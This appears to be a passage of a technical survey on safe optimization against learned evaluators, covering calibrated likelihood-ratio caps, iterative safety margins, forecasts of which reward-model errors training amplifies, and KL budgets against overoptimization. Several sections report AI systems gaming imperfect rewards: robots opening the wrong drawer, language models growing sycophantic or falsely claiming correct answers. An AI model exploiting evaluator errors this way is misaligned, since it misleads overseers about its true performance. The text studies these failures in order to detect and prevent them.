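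A system can enforce the cap without retraining the policy by drawing answers from the safe policy and accepting each with a probability that depends on the two policies' ratio. In the example this takes an average of 6.25 draws per accepted answer, and a looser cap takes more computing. For very loose caps, drawing from the optimized policy and rejecting some of its answers takes less computing.

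The bound of five times 1% is usually too pessimistic, because it assumes that the new policy raises every violation to the cap. Calibration data from the safe policy show what the new policy would actually do, and so allow a looser cap. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a cap so low that the capped policy is practically the safe one.
2. Weight each calibration action by how much more likely it is under the capped policy than under the policies that produced the data.
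3. Add one imaginary action that has the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight.
4. Compute the weighted average loss. If it is within the tolerance α, raise the cap and repeat. If not, stop and use the last cap that passed.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration actions with 10 violations, α is 5%, and the worst loss is 1. At some cap, each violation has a weight of 3, all 1,000 weights add up to 1,000, and the largest possible weight is 5. The estimated risk is (30 + 5)/1,005, or 3.5%, so the cap passes. With 100 actions, one violation, and weights that add up to 100, the estimate is (3 + 5)/105, or 7.6%, so the cap fails. The imaginary action adds the 5 to the top and bottom of each fraction, and it raises the estimate more when there are fewer real actions.

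The direction of the search matters because the risk can rise and fall several times as the cap goes up. A procedure that looked at all the caps and took the highest one with a low estimate could pick a lucky value beyond a dangerous region. Stopping at the first failure prevents that. It does not remove the selection bias entirely, and the theorem states how much can remain:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

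B is the worst possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration example is replaced by another. If α is 5%, B is 1 and ε is 0.01, the guaranteed limit is 5.95%.

Damani and colleagues also filtered their protein designs by a likelihood ratio, but they had to pick the cutoff by hand. Here the tolerated risk determines the cutoff.

Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments:

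- In the first, a filter removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false, which can go up or down as the filter gets stricter. Over 25 random splits of the data, the cautious search kept the average loss at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the methods it was compared with. No policy changed in this experiment, so it tests only the search.
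- The second experiment had a model choose which data to learn from next, with a limit of 20% on choices that broke a constraint. The method kept to the limit on all three datasets (robot arm movements, airfoil noise and healthcare use) while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without the limit.
- In the third, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. The cap held the rate to the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no cap at all.

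The last result is more about efficiency than safety, since few people would accept a 60% failure rate as a safety limit. The capped policy probably did better because it wasted fewer trials.

The method requires a policy whose risk is known to be within the tolerance, and the system must be able to compute how likely each policy is to choose an action. The mix of prompts or situations must stay the same. The safe policy must also give every action some probability, and if it almost never takes a very good action, the cap keeps the new policy from taking that action often.

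The guarantee requires exact weights, which under feedback depend on every order in which the data could have arisen. Even 20 observations can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by treating all earlier policies as one mixture. Guo and colleagues point out that no theorem establishes how close these approximate weights are to the exact ones.

### Bounding all the candidates at once

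The cap limits the average risk over possible calibration sets, so the policy from a particular set can still exceed the tolerance. If 90% of calibration sets lead to a policy with a risk of 2% and the other 10% lead to one with a risk of 22%, the average is 4%. That would satisfy a tolerance of 5%, but one deployment in ten would far exceed it.

Guo and colleagues aim for a limit that holds with high probability for the policy actually deployed. They consider the largest amount by which the data understate the risk of *any* candidate:

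T = max over candidates of (true risk − estimated risk)

Let q be a number that T exceeds with probability at most δ. If a system accepts only candidates whose estimated risk plus q is within the tolerance, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted candidate is safe. The system can then choose any of them, such as the one with the highest reward. If no candidate passes, it uses a known safe policy.

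The earlier example of 20 policies shows the tradeoff in such a correction. If the engineers accept only policies with at most two violations in 100 cases, the chance that they accept at least one policy with a true violation rate of 10% drops from 69% to about 4%. But this rule also rejects a policy with a true rate of 3% more than half the time.

The distribution of T is unknown, so the method simulates it. It multiplies each observation's contribution to the estimation error by a random number, takes the largest resulting error over all candidates, and repeats this many times. The simulation becomes exact only as the number of rounds grows without limit, so the guarantee is asymptotic and does not cover a system's first few rounds.

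In the experiments, the method had the lowest risk of those compared on three tasks. The risk limits were 4% for missed cases in breast cancer diagnosis, 10% for choosing the worst investment, and 10% for wrong answers to safety questions. The safety questions don't test feedback, because the team fixed the sequence of language models in advance. On the medical claims from the experiment described above, the method also kept the risk below the target as often as required. The search by Prinster and colleagues, which aims only to keep the average risk below the target, did not.

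### Adding a margin for each update

A cap on likelihood ratios does not work for a controller that always takes the same action in the same state. Switching to a different action raises that action's probability from zero to one, which no finite cap allows. For such controllers, engineers can instead bound how much the error changes for a given change in action.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use the example of a car near a pedestrian who reacts to it. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and stays clear of everything within a radius r of the prediction. A smaller radius lets the car drive more directly, but this changes how the pedestrian walks and may make the prediction worse. The radius for the next policy is

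r(j+1) = q(j) + M(j+1)

The first term, q(j), is the error limit calibrated on runs with the current policy j. The margin M(j+1) is the most that switching to the next policy could add to the error. It equals the largest change in the car's actions multiplied by a constant that describes how strongly the pedestrian can react.

The next policy depends on the radius, and the radius depends on the next policy, so both sides of the equation contain the unknown. If the margin is at most κ times the change in the radius, a formula gives the answer. When the calibrated limit is below the current radius, it is

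r(j+1) = (q(j) + κ · r(j)) / (1 + κ)

Suppose the current radius is 2 m, the calibrated limit is 0.8 m and κ is 0.25. The new radius is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 m. This is the 0.8 m limit plus a margin of 0.24 m, a quarter of the 0.96 m by which the radius shrank. The next update can shrink the radius again, with a smaller margin.

If the calibrated limit is above the current radius, the new radius is (q(j) − κ · r(j)) / (1 − κ), which works only if κ is below 1. The constant κ plays the same role as the product of slope and gain in the theorem of Dean and colleagues, because a change in the radius changes the error, which changes the radius. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3.

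The constant behind the margin can become very large. Suppose the car changes its action by the same amount at each of 50 steps. If the pedestrian's deviations neither grow nor shrink on their own, the total effect is 50 times the effect of one step. If deviations can grow by 10% per step, the total in the worst case is more than 1,100 times the effect of one step. Engineers can estimate the constant from data, but then the guarantee also depends on the estimate. They also need a first radius known to be safe.

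In a simulation with a target of 90%, the radius shrank and settled near 0.78 m, and the pedestrian stayed inside it at the target rate throughout. When the team calibrated after each update but left out the margin, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside the radius dropped to near zero in the early rounds, then recovered once the policy stopped changing much. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 m, which the pedestrian almost always left.

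In each round, the 90% guarantee has a 5% chance of failing because the calibration data may be unrepresentative. Over 20 rounds these probabilities add up to 100%, so we have no assurance that the guarantee holds in every round. Lowering the failure probability to 0.25% per round fixes this with a small adjustment. With 1,000 runs per round, it means using roughly the 95.5th percentile of the errors instead of the 93.9th.

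The other experiments show less need for the margin. In a simulation of a drone among five others, the radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m, but none of the methods compared led to a collision, with or without a margin. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions and did so whatever the first one did. The radius settled in this experiment, although the paper doesn't prove that it will for the κ used, 0.6.

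The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applies the same rule to errors in a learned model of the dynamics. In their test, a simulated vehicle had to get through a maze of 17 round obstacles, and the target was again for the error limit to hold in 90% of runs. It held in 66.8% of runs with a single calibration, 87.2% with repeated calibration and no margin, and 99.8% with repeated calibration and the margin. The vehicle avoided the obstacles in every run under all three versions.

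The margin keeps the error limit valid, and the result of 99.8% against a target of 90% suggests that it is larger than necessary. The drone and maze experiments don't show whether the margin prevents accidents, because no accidents occurred with any method. A system with an invalid limit has lost a protection, but it can run for a long time before it needs that protection.

### Retraining the evaluator on reweighted data

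Instead of bounding the evaluator's error, developers can also try to make the evaluator accurate on the outputs the current policy produces. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) do this for language models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. During optimization, their method repeatedly retrains the reward model on the original human comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers have become more likely under the current policy.

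The method needs no new answers or human labels. In experiments with summarization and chatbot data, it led to better policies than standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. But it gives no bound on the remaining error.

The error bound also depends on how many of the old comparisons are still relevant. If people compared two independently drawn answers, the weight of the comparison is the product of two likelihood ratios, one for each answer. When the logarithms of these ratios are normally distributed and the policy has moved by 1 nat, 10,000 weighted comparisons carry about as much information as 180 unweighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size. At 2 nats, the figure is about 3. Developers can cap the largest weights to keep more of the data, but this only partly corrects for the policy change. Developers also need new labels for kinds of answers that are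 missing from the old data, such as the one worthless answer in 1,000 that the raters never saw, because reweighting can't account for them.

### Where the measured loss comes from

Calibrating on every position, capping the policy and adding margins all require measuring the loss with something more reliable than the component being tested. Dixit and colleagues got the chairs' true positions from the simulator or a motion-capture system. The car's planner could compare each prediction with the path the pedestrian actually took. The medical experiment labeled each claim by checking it against reference answers, so its guarantee is about agreement with that check, and any mistakes in the check also affect the guarantee.

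If the loss comes from the evaluator itself, correct calibration can still understate the real risk. Suppose a safe policy gives harmful answers 2% of the time and an AI judge detects half of them. The measured violation rate is then 1%, and capping the final ratio at 5 keeps the rate of harmful answers the judge can detect at or below 5%. But the harmful answers it misses can also become five times as likely, so the real rate can reach 10%.

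The inequality behind the cap still holds in this case because it does not depend on the judge. The new policy is at most five times as harmful as the safe one, however the judge labels the answers. Using those labels to choose a looser cap is riskier. If optimization favors harmful answers that the judge misses, their weights rise while their recorded loss stays at zero. Each of these answers then lowers the estimated risk, which causes the procedure to loosen the cap further.

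## Predicting which evaluator errors training will amplify

A cap or a margin limits the damage an evaluator's errors can do, but doesn't identify which errors training will favor. Developers would like to know this before paying for a training run. Luo and colleagues found a way to forecast these errors from a few hundred runs of the starting policy. They worked mostly in simulation, with robots whose reward models take video as input, and repeated their main comparison on a physical arm.

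### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In the drawer task, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the robot pulls that drawer more than 20 mm further without completing the task, the run counts as a wrong-object failure. In most of the other failed runs, the robot makes little progress of any kind.

The reward model Robometer receives eight video frames and the instruction, and its reward is the estimated probability that the robot has succeeded. The control runs used a true reward, which the simulator calculated from how far the middle drawer had opened. Both groups started from the same policy, trained only on demonstrations, and used PPO with the same training budget. The team did five training runs with each reward, and three with another reward model, RoboReward-8B. They then tested every policy on the same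 512 simulated trials.

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of the trials and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point increase under the true reward is within the margin of error. The groups differed only in their reward, so the reward models must have caused the extra wrong-object failures.

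The success rate also makes Robometer's training look better than it was. An attempt where the robot opens both drawers counts as a success, and these made up about half of the added successes. In a larger comparison with eight training runs per reward, successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points under Robometer and by 10.8 points under the true reward.

The team then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real robot arm without further training, with 120 attempts per group. The starting policy had wrong-object failures in 8.3% of attempts, the Robometer policies in 24.2%, and the policies trained on the true reward in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true reward. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the Robometer and true-reward policies has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is much clearer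 than its size.

### Why the usual checks passed

Robometer passed both checks that developers usually run on a reward model. It separated successes from failures before training, and the success rate went up during training.

The standard measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The 0.850 and 0.539 mentioned earlier are Robometer's AUROCs on the starting policy's runs, against all failures and against wrong-object failures alone. The overall figure is a weighted average:

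overall AUROC = λ · (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC against other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, 72 out of 424, or 17%. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against these failures and 0.914 against the others, so its overall AUROC was 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

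Robometer's scores seem to depend on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction names. Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos with the instruction changed to "open the top drawer." The average score rose from 0.68 to 0.75 for runs that had opened the middle drawer and fell from 0.62 to 0.60 for runs that had opened the top drawer. When they changed the instruction to picking up a cup, every class of run averaged below 0.02.

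The success rate went up because successes and wrong-object failures both replaced failures that had achieved little. The team tracked these changes in a further study that began from a different policy. Over five training runs with Robometer, 302 trials changed from other failures to successes and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 changed from wrong-object failure to success.

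Language models can show the same pattern. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which models learned shortcuts, such as claiming too often that their answers were correct. In some cases the usual performance score stayed level or improved while the shortcut became more common.

### Which outcomes grow

The forecast comes from the exponential tilt described in the first section, the factor exp(score/β) by which ideal KL-penalized training multiplies each outcome's starting probability. The factor arises because, at the optimum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another can't improve the objective. The quantity

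score − β · log( new probability / starting probability )

must therefore be the same for every outcome. Solving for the new probability gives the exponential factor, along with a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

For a whole class of outcomes, such as all wrong-object failures, this becomes

new share = old share × (average of exp(score/β) in the class) / (average of exp(score/β) over all outcomes)

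If the penalty is heavy, 1/β is small and exp(score/β) is close to 1 + score/β. The formula then simplifies to

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (class mean score − overall mean score)/β)

Under weak optimization, a class of outcomes becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean. A class of failures can therefore become more common even if the reward model correctly ranks it below success.

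On the drawer task, the overall mean score was 0.32 because most runs failed and received low scores. The table applies the exponential factor with 1/β = 2, using each class's mean score for every run in that class.

| Outcome | Starting runs (of 512) | Mean score | exp(2 × score) | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 88 | 0.64 | 3.60 | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 72 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 14% | 23% |
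| Other failure | 352 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 69% | 47% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both grow by well over half, at the expense of the other failures.

This calculation ignores the spread of scores within each class. Suppose half the runs in a class score 0 and half score 1, for a mean of 0.5. At 1/β = 2 their average factor is (1 + 7.39)/2 = 4.19, versus 2.72 if every run scores 0.5. At 1/β = 0.1 the two factors are almost identical. Class means are therefore enough for weak optimization, but the highest scores in each class matter more as optimization gets stronger. The next section covers the fall in true reward that can follow.

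To account for the spread, Luo and colleagues reweighted each of the 512 runs by its score, choosing β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. For Robometer, the reweighting predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. The measured increases over eight training runs were 10.0 points for success and 10.2 points for wrong-object failures.

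The predicted sizes were further off for some other rewards. For policies trained on the output of a verifier, a small classifier fitted to the simulator's success labels, the calculation predicted a gain in success of 33 points, but the actual gain was 16. The method predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

### Agreement with false beliefs

The same condition applies to sycophancy in language models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that weak optimization makes a model agree more often with a user's stated false belief if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher mean score than answers that correct the user.

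To test how often this happens, they took many factual questions in which the user suggests something false and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then split the questions by this result and applied best-of-n sampling to a standard model's answers. Increasing n made the chosen answers more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favored agreement and less sycophantic where it favored correction.

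This experiment only selected among answers the model had already given. The drawer experiments are a harder test of the rule because training changed the policy.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in mean scores to the human comparisons. In the usual reward model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The agreeing answer then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds in its favor are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so an ideal reward model scores corrections higher on average. Counting which kind of answer wins more often can therefore give the wrong forecast.

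They derive a correction too. Subtracting a penalty from the score of agreeing answers keeps agreement at its starting level, and the smallest sufficient penalty is

β · log( average of exp(score/β) for agreeing answers / average of exp(score/β) for all other answers )

In the drawer table, the factor is 3.39 for wrong-object failures and averages 1.87 for all other runs. With β = 0.5, subtracting 0.30 from the score of each wrong-object failure would hold their share at 14%. Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction in training. It requires a detector for the unwanted behavior, and they point out that optimizing against such a detector can exploit its mistakes.

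### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation trials.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model that the developers plan to use.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the runs they compete with.

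The labels can come from a simulator or from people watching the videos. The check took between 120 and 512 runs in these studies, while training once took 5,040. The check can also use real footage. On videos of the physical robot running its starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all runs together.

The check predicted the result correctly in all nine studies in which the team trained the full policy. The team made seven of these predictions before training. The last column compares the change in wrong-object failures with the change under the true reward, in percentage points.

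| Task | Reward | Forecast | Wrong-object failures, before and after | Difference from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | Rise (made afterward) | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | Rise | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer | Robometer's published training recipe | Rise | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, different starting policy | Robometer | Rise (made afterward) | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
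| Drawer | Repaired Robometer | No rise | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, decoy in favored position | Robometer | Rise | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target in favored position | Robometer | No rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, two decoy colors | Robometer | No rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, decoy in favored position | Repaired Robometer | No rise | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

Guessing by coin flip would get all seven forecasts right less than 1% of the time. But these studies share two tasks and mostly one reward model, so they are not seven independent tests.

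In smaller experiments, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the policy's movements, which comes close to meeting the formula's assumptions. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. In the five drawer runs with Robometer, the measured change had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the mean score of wrong-object failures and the overall mean, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures. Five runs is a small sample, but it suggests that even an AUROC calculated for the right class of failures is a poor predictor of that change.

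### What competes with what

The last step of the check requires judging which runs a failure competes with, and in the stacking task the forecast depends on that judgment. The robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chooses a cube by its position. When the team swapped the positions of the target and a decoy of nearly the same red, the policy largely kept picking from the same places and so stacked the other cube.

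Training such a policy mainly shifts its preference between the two positions. Wrong stacks therefore replace correct ones, so the relevant comparison is between those two classes. Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot used.

With the near-red decoy in the second position, Robometer's scores averaged 0.67 for wrong stacks and 0.55 for correct ones. The team predicted that training with Robometer would increase wrong stacks, and they rose from 20% to 69% of trials. Training on the true reward instead eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, the scores averaged 0.73 for correct stacks and 0.52 for wrong ones. The team predicted no increase, and training with Robometer eliminated the wrong stacks.

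The overall mean in the swapped arrangement was 0.34, well below the 0.52 for wrong stacks. Testers who used the comparison from the drawer task would have wrongly predicted a rise there. Luo and colleagues fixed their forecasts before each set of training runs, so they did not choose the comparison to fit the result. But they could choose the right comparison only because they had examined how the starting policy picks a cube, and testers would need to do similar work for a new task.

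### Forecasts for language models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related forecast for the company's language model Beam. It uses two measurements from before reinforcement learning: the fraction π of answers that show a behavior, and the advantage g, which is how far those answers score above the alternatives, in standard deviations. The odds of the behavior are π/(1 − π), and their logarithm changes at a rate proportional to

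g · π · (1 − π)

Behaviors spread when g is positive and decline when it is negative. This equation describes how fast they do so, whereas the exponential factor gives the end point of ideal training. For the same advantage, a behavior found in 1% of answers initially spreads about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them. This fits Shang and colleagues' earlier finding that very rare answers have little influence on training.

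Reflection AI fitted the single unknown constant on one training run and reused it for the others. A version of the equation for rewards predicted how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler forecast, based on the starting model's best result in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. Both correlations are for rewards, but Reflection AI reports that the equation also predicted whether misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The company used such forecasts to change its rewards and reduce habits such as unnecessary formatting.

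### Repairing the reward

When the check flags a reward model, developers have to change the reward, because training more gently doesn't solve the problem. In the drawer study with the different starting policy, wrong-object failures increased along with success at every checkpoint.

Robometer wrongly gave credit for moving an object that the instruction did not mention. Luo and colleagues removed this credit by changing the reward model's input. After each run, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight video frames, put every unnamed object back in its original position while leaving the robot and the named objects as they were, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames with the original instruction.

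On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points, about as much as training on the true reward, and did not significantly increase wrong-object failures. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong stacks. On the physical arm, the drawer policies had 18.3% success and 10.8% wrong-object failures.

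The team tried several simpler fixes, which failed:

- Rendering the final state a second time without moving anything back still led to 47 to 91 wrong stacks in 128 trials. The improvement therefore came from resetting the objects.
- Giving no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm reduced the number of successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly all of the starting policy's successes had nudged another drawer, so this rule punished them as well.
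- Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the ranking worse. Wrong-object failures then scored above most successes, because Robometer doesn't respond properly to the name of the drawer.

The successful repair needs a simulator that can restore and edit a scene, but no labels. It also relies on the robot having no good reason to move objects that the instruction doesn't name. If the instruction is to fetch a cup from a closed cupboard, the robot has to open a door that the instruction doesn't mention, and resetting the door would hide a necessary step.

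Training on the verifier also worked, raising success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. But developers had to collect labeled runs to train the verifier, including runs by policies already optimized against learned rewards.

### What the check can miss

The check compares only the classes that the testers have defined. If they had put all failures of the drawer task in one class, that class's mean score would have been about 0.25, below the overall mean of 0.32. The testers would then have correctly predicted that failures as a whole would decline, but not that one kind of failure would become more common.

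Testers who don't know which classes to define can begin by watching the runs with the highest scores. In the study with the different starting policy, Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score about 21,000 runs from before and during training. The robot had opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the 16 highest-scoring runs.

Some unwanted behavior also spreads without any evaluator error. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When only 10% or 25% were correct, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training.

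The reward was accurate for every answer, so a search for overrated failures would have found nothing. But following the suggestion was often a good way to earn the reward. To catch this, testers would have to group all the answers that follow the suggestion, including those where the suggestion is right, and compare their mean reward with that of the other answers.

Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation from evolutionary biology to explain such changes. A training step multiplies each answer's probability by some factor. By this equation, the average of a fixed property of answers changes during the step by the covariance between that property and the factor. The equation closely matched the measured changes, but it can explain them only afterward, because the factors aren't known until the step is done. The check by Luo and colleagues instead estimates the factors in advance from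 the scores.

Finally, reweighting can't create an outcome that the starting policy never produces, but training can. A few hundred runs can also miss a rare failure, like the worthless answer in the earlier 1-in-1,000 example. Developers can repeat the check on policies saved during training, with new labels each time, to see whether a new kind of failure has appeared and how the reward model scores it.

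## Deciding how hard to optimize against a learned evaluator

Developers who have chosen a reward model still have to decide how far to optimize the policy against it. More optimization improves quality at first, but after some point the reward model's errors reverse those gains. Developers usually limit optimization with a KL budget, which is the maximum KL divergence, in nats, allowed between the policy and its starting version.

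### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this tradeoff in 2022. Paying people to judge answers at every strength of optimization would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They used 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

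The gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure the gain from the starting policy. Two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A larger b means that its errors take over sooner.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the peak is at d = a/(2b), or a KL divergence of a²/(4b²), and the gain there is a²/(4b). Suppose the measured gain is 0.75 at 1 nat and 1.0 at 4 nats. Dividing each gain by d gives a − b·d, which is 0.75 at d = 1 and 0.5 at d = 2, so a is 1 and b is 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. At 16 nats the gain is back to zero.

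By the same method, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formulas also give the fraction of the peak value lost by stopping at a given multiple of the peak's d, and this fraction is the same for all values of a and b.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
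| One half | 91% | 95% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Overshooting costs more than undershooting by the same factor, so developers who are unsure where the peak is should aim below it.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well, which is better evidence than a fit to existing data. However, they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so developers can't work out where the gold score peaks from the proxy score they see during training.

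Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training earlier. Policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold score at the same KL divergence, although a penalty raised the proxy score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump in three of these methods. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. With a loose KL constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse, so developers who save only the final model would miss the best one.

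### How much optimization the data support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, the qualities of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than

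σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof bounds the gain once by the budget and once by the data.

For the budget, the proof uses a general inequality. The average of any quantity under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(quantity) under the old one. Take the quantity to be t times a response's quality above the mean. The starting policy chooses without knowing the qualities, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. This gives

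t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one outside this set yields only average quality. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. Even a policy with access to their exact qualities could do no better than pick the best one, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m).

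Suppose p is 1% and developers have 100,000 comparisons. The data then support log(2,001), or about 7.6 nats, and the gain is at most 3.9σ. A million comparisons support 9.9 nats and a gain of at most 4.4σ. Ten times more data adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats, and raises the maximum gain by 14%. Doubling the original maximum would take about 800 trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to get a complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of about exp(K) relevant responses and picks the highest-ranked. This construction uses many comparisons on few responses, so ten times more data supports only about 1.15 more nats, and the 2.3 nats are an upper estimate.

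The theorem explains why the gain stops growing but not why it falls. Its proxy reward is the exact expected quality given the comparisons, so optimizing it never lowers average quality. A real reward model also assigns confident but unreliable scores to responses unlike any in its data, and optimizing against those scores can lower quality once K exceeds what the data support.

To test the law, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score at any n. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. The fit was about as good when they replaced best-of-n sampling with the exponential reweighting of the previous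 section. With realistic noise, which flipped a third of the labels, the line explained 95% to 96% of the variation.

Growth proportional to √M explained only 72% to 80% of the variation in the noiseless runs, so the data clearly favor very slow growth. The square root of the logarithm is less certain, because a line in log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. These fits describe the height of the peak. The matching rule for the budget, K ≈ log(pM), comes from the theory, and nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. Developers can therefore use the rule to adjust a budget they have already measured, but can't calculate one from scratch.

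### When a KL budget does not protect

A small budget gives no protection against a large error on an answer the policy already gives often. If the starting policy gives some answer half the time, always giving it uses only log 2, or 0.7 nats, of the budget. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an exact example with a few possible outputs and a starting true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare, bad outputs, flexible optimization raises true reward to 0.67 before it falls to 0.40, while a tightly restricted search ends at 0.60. When the proxy instead overrates the most common output, the same kind of restricted search lowers true reward to 0.04 while the proxy reward rises to 0.87.

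The other exception comes from extremely large errors on extremely rare answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from that policy. Suppose an answer overrated by t points has a starting probability of about 1/t³. Each row of the table shows a policy that gives one such answer more often and otherwise matches the starting policy.

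| Overrated by | Starting probability | New probability | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) | Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 10 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 10 | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 10 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

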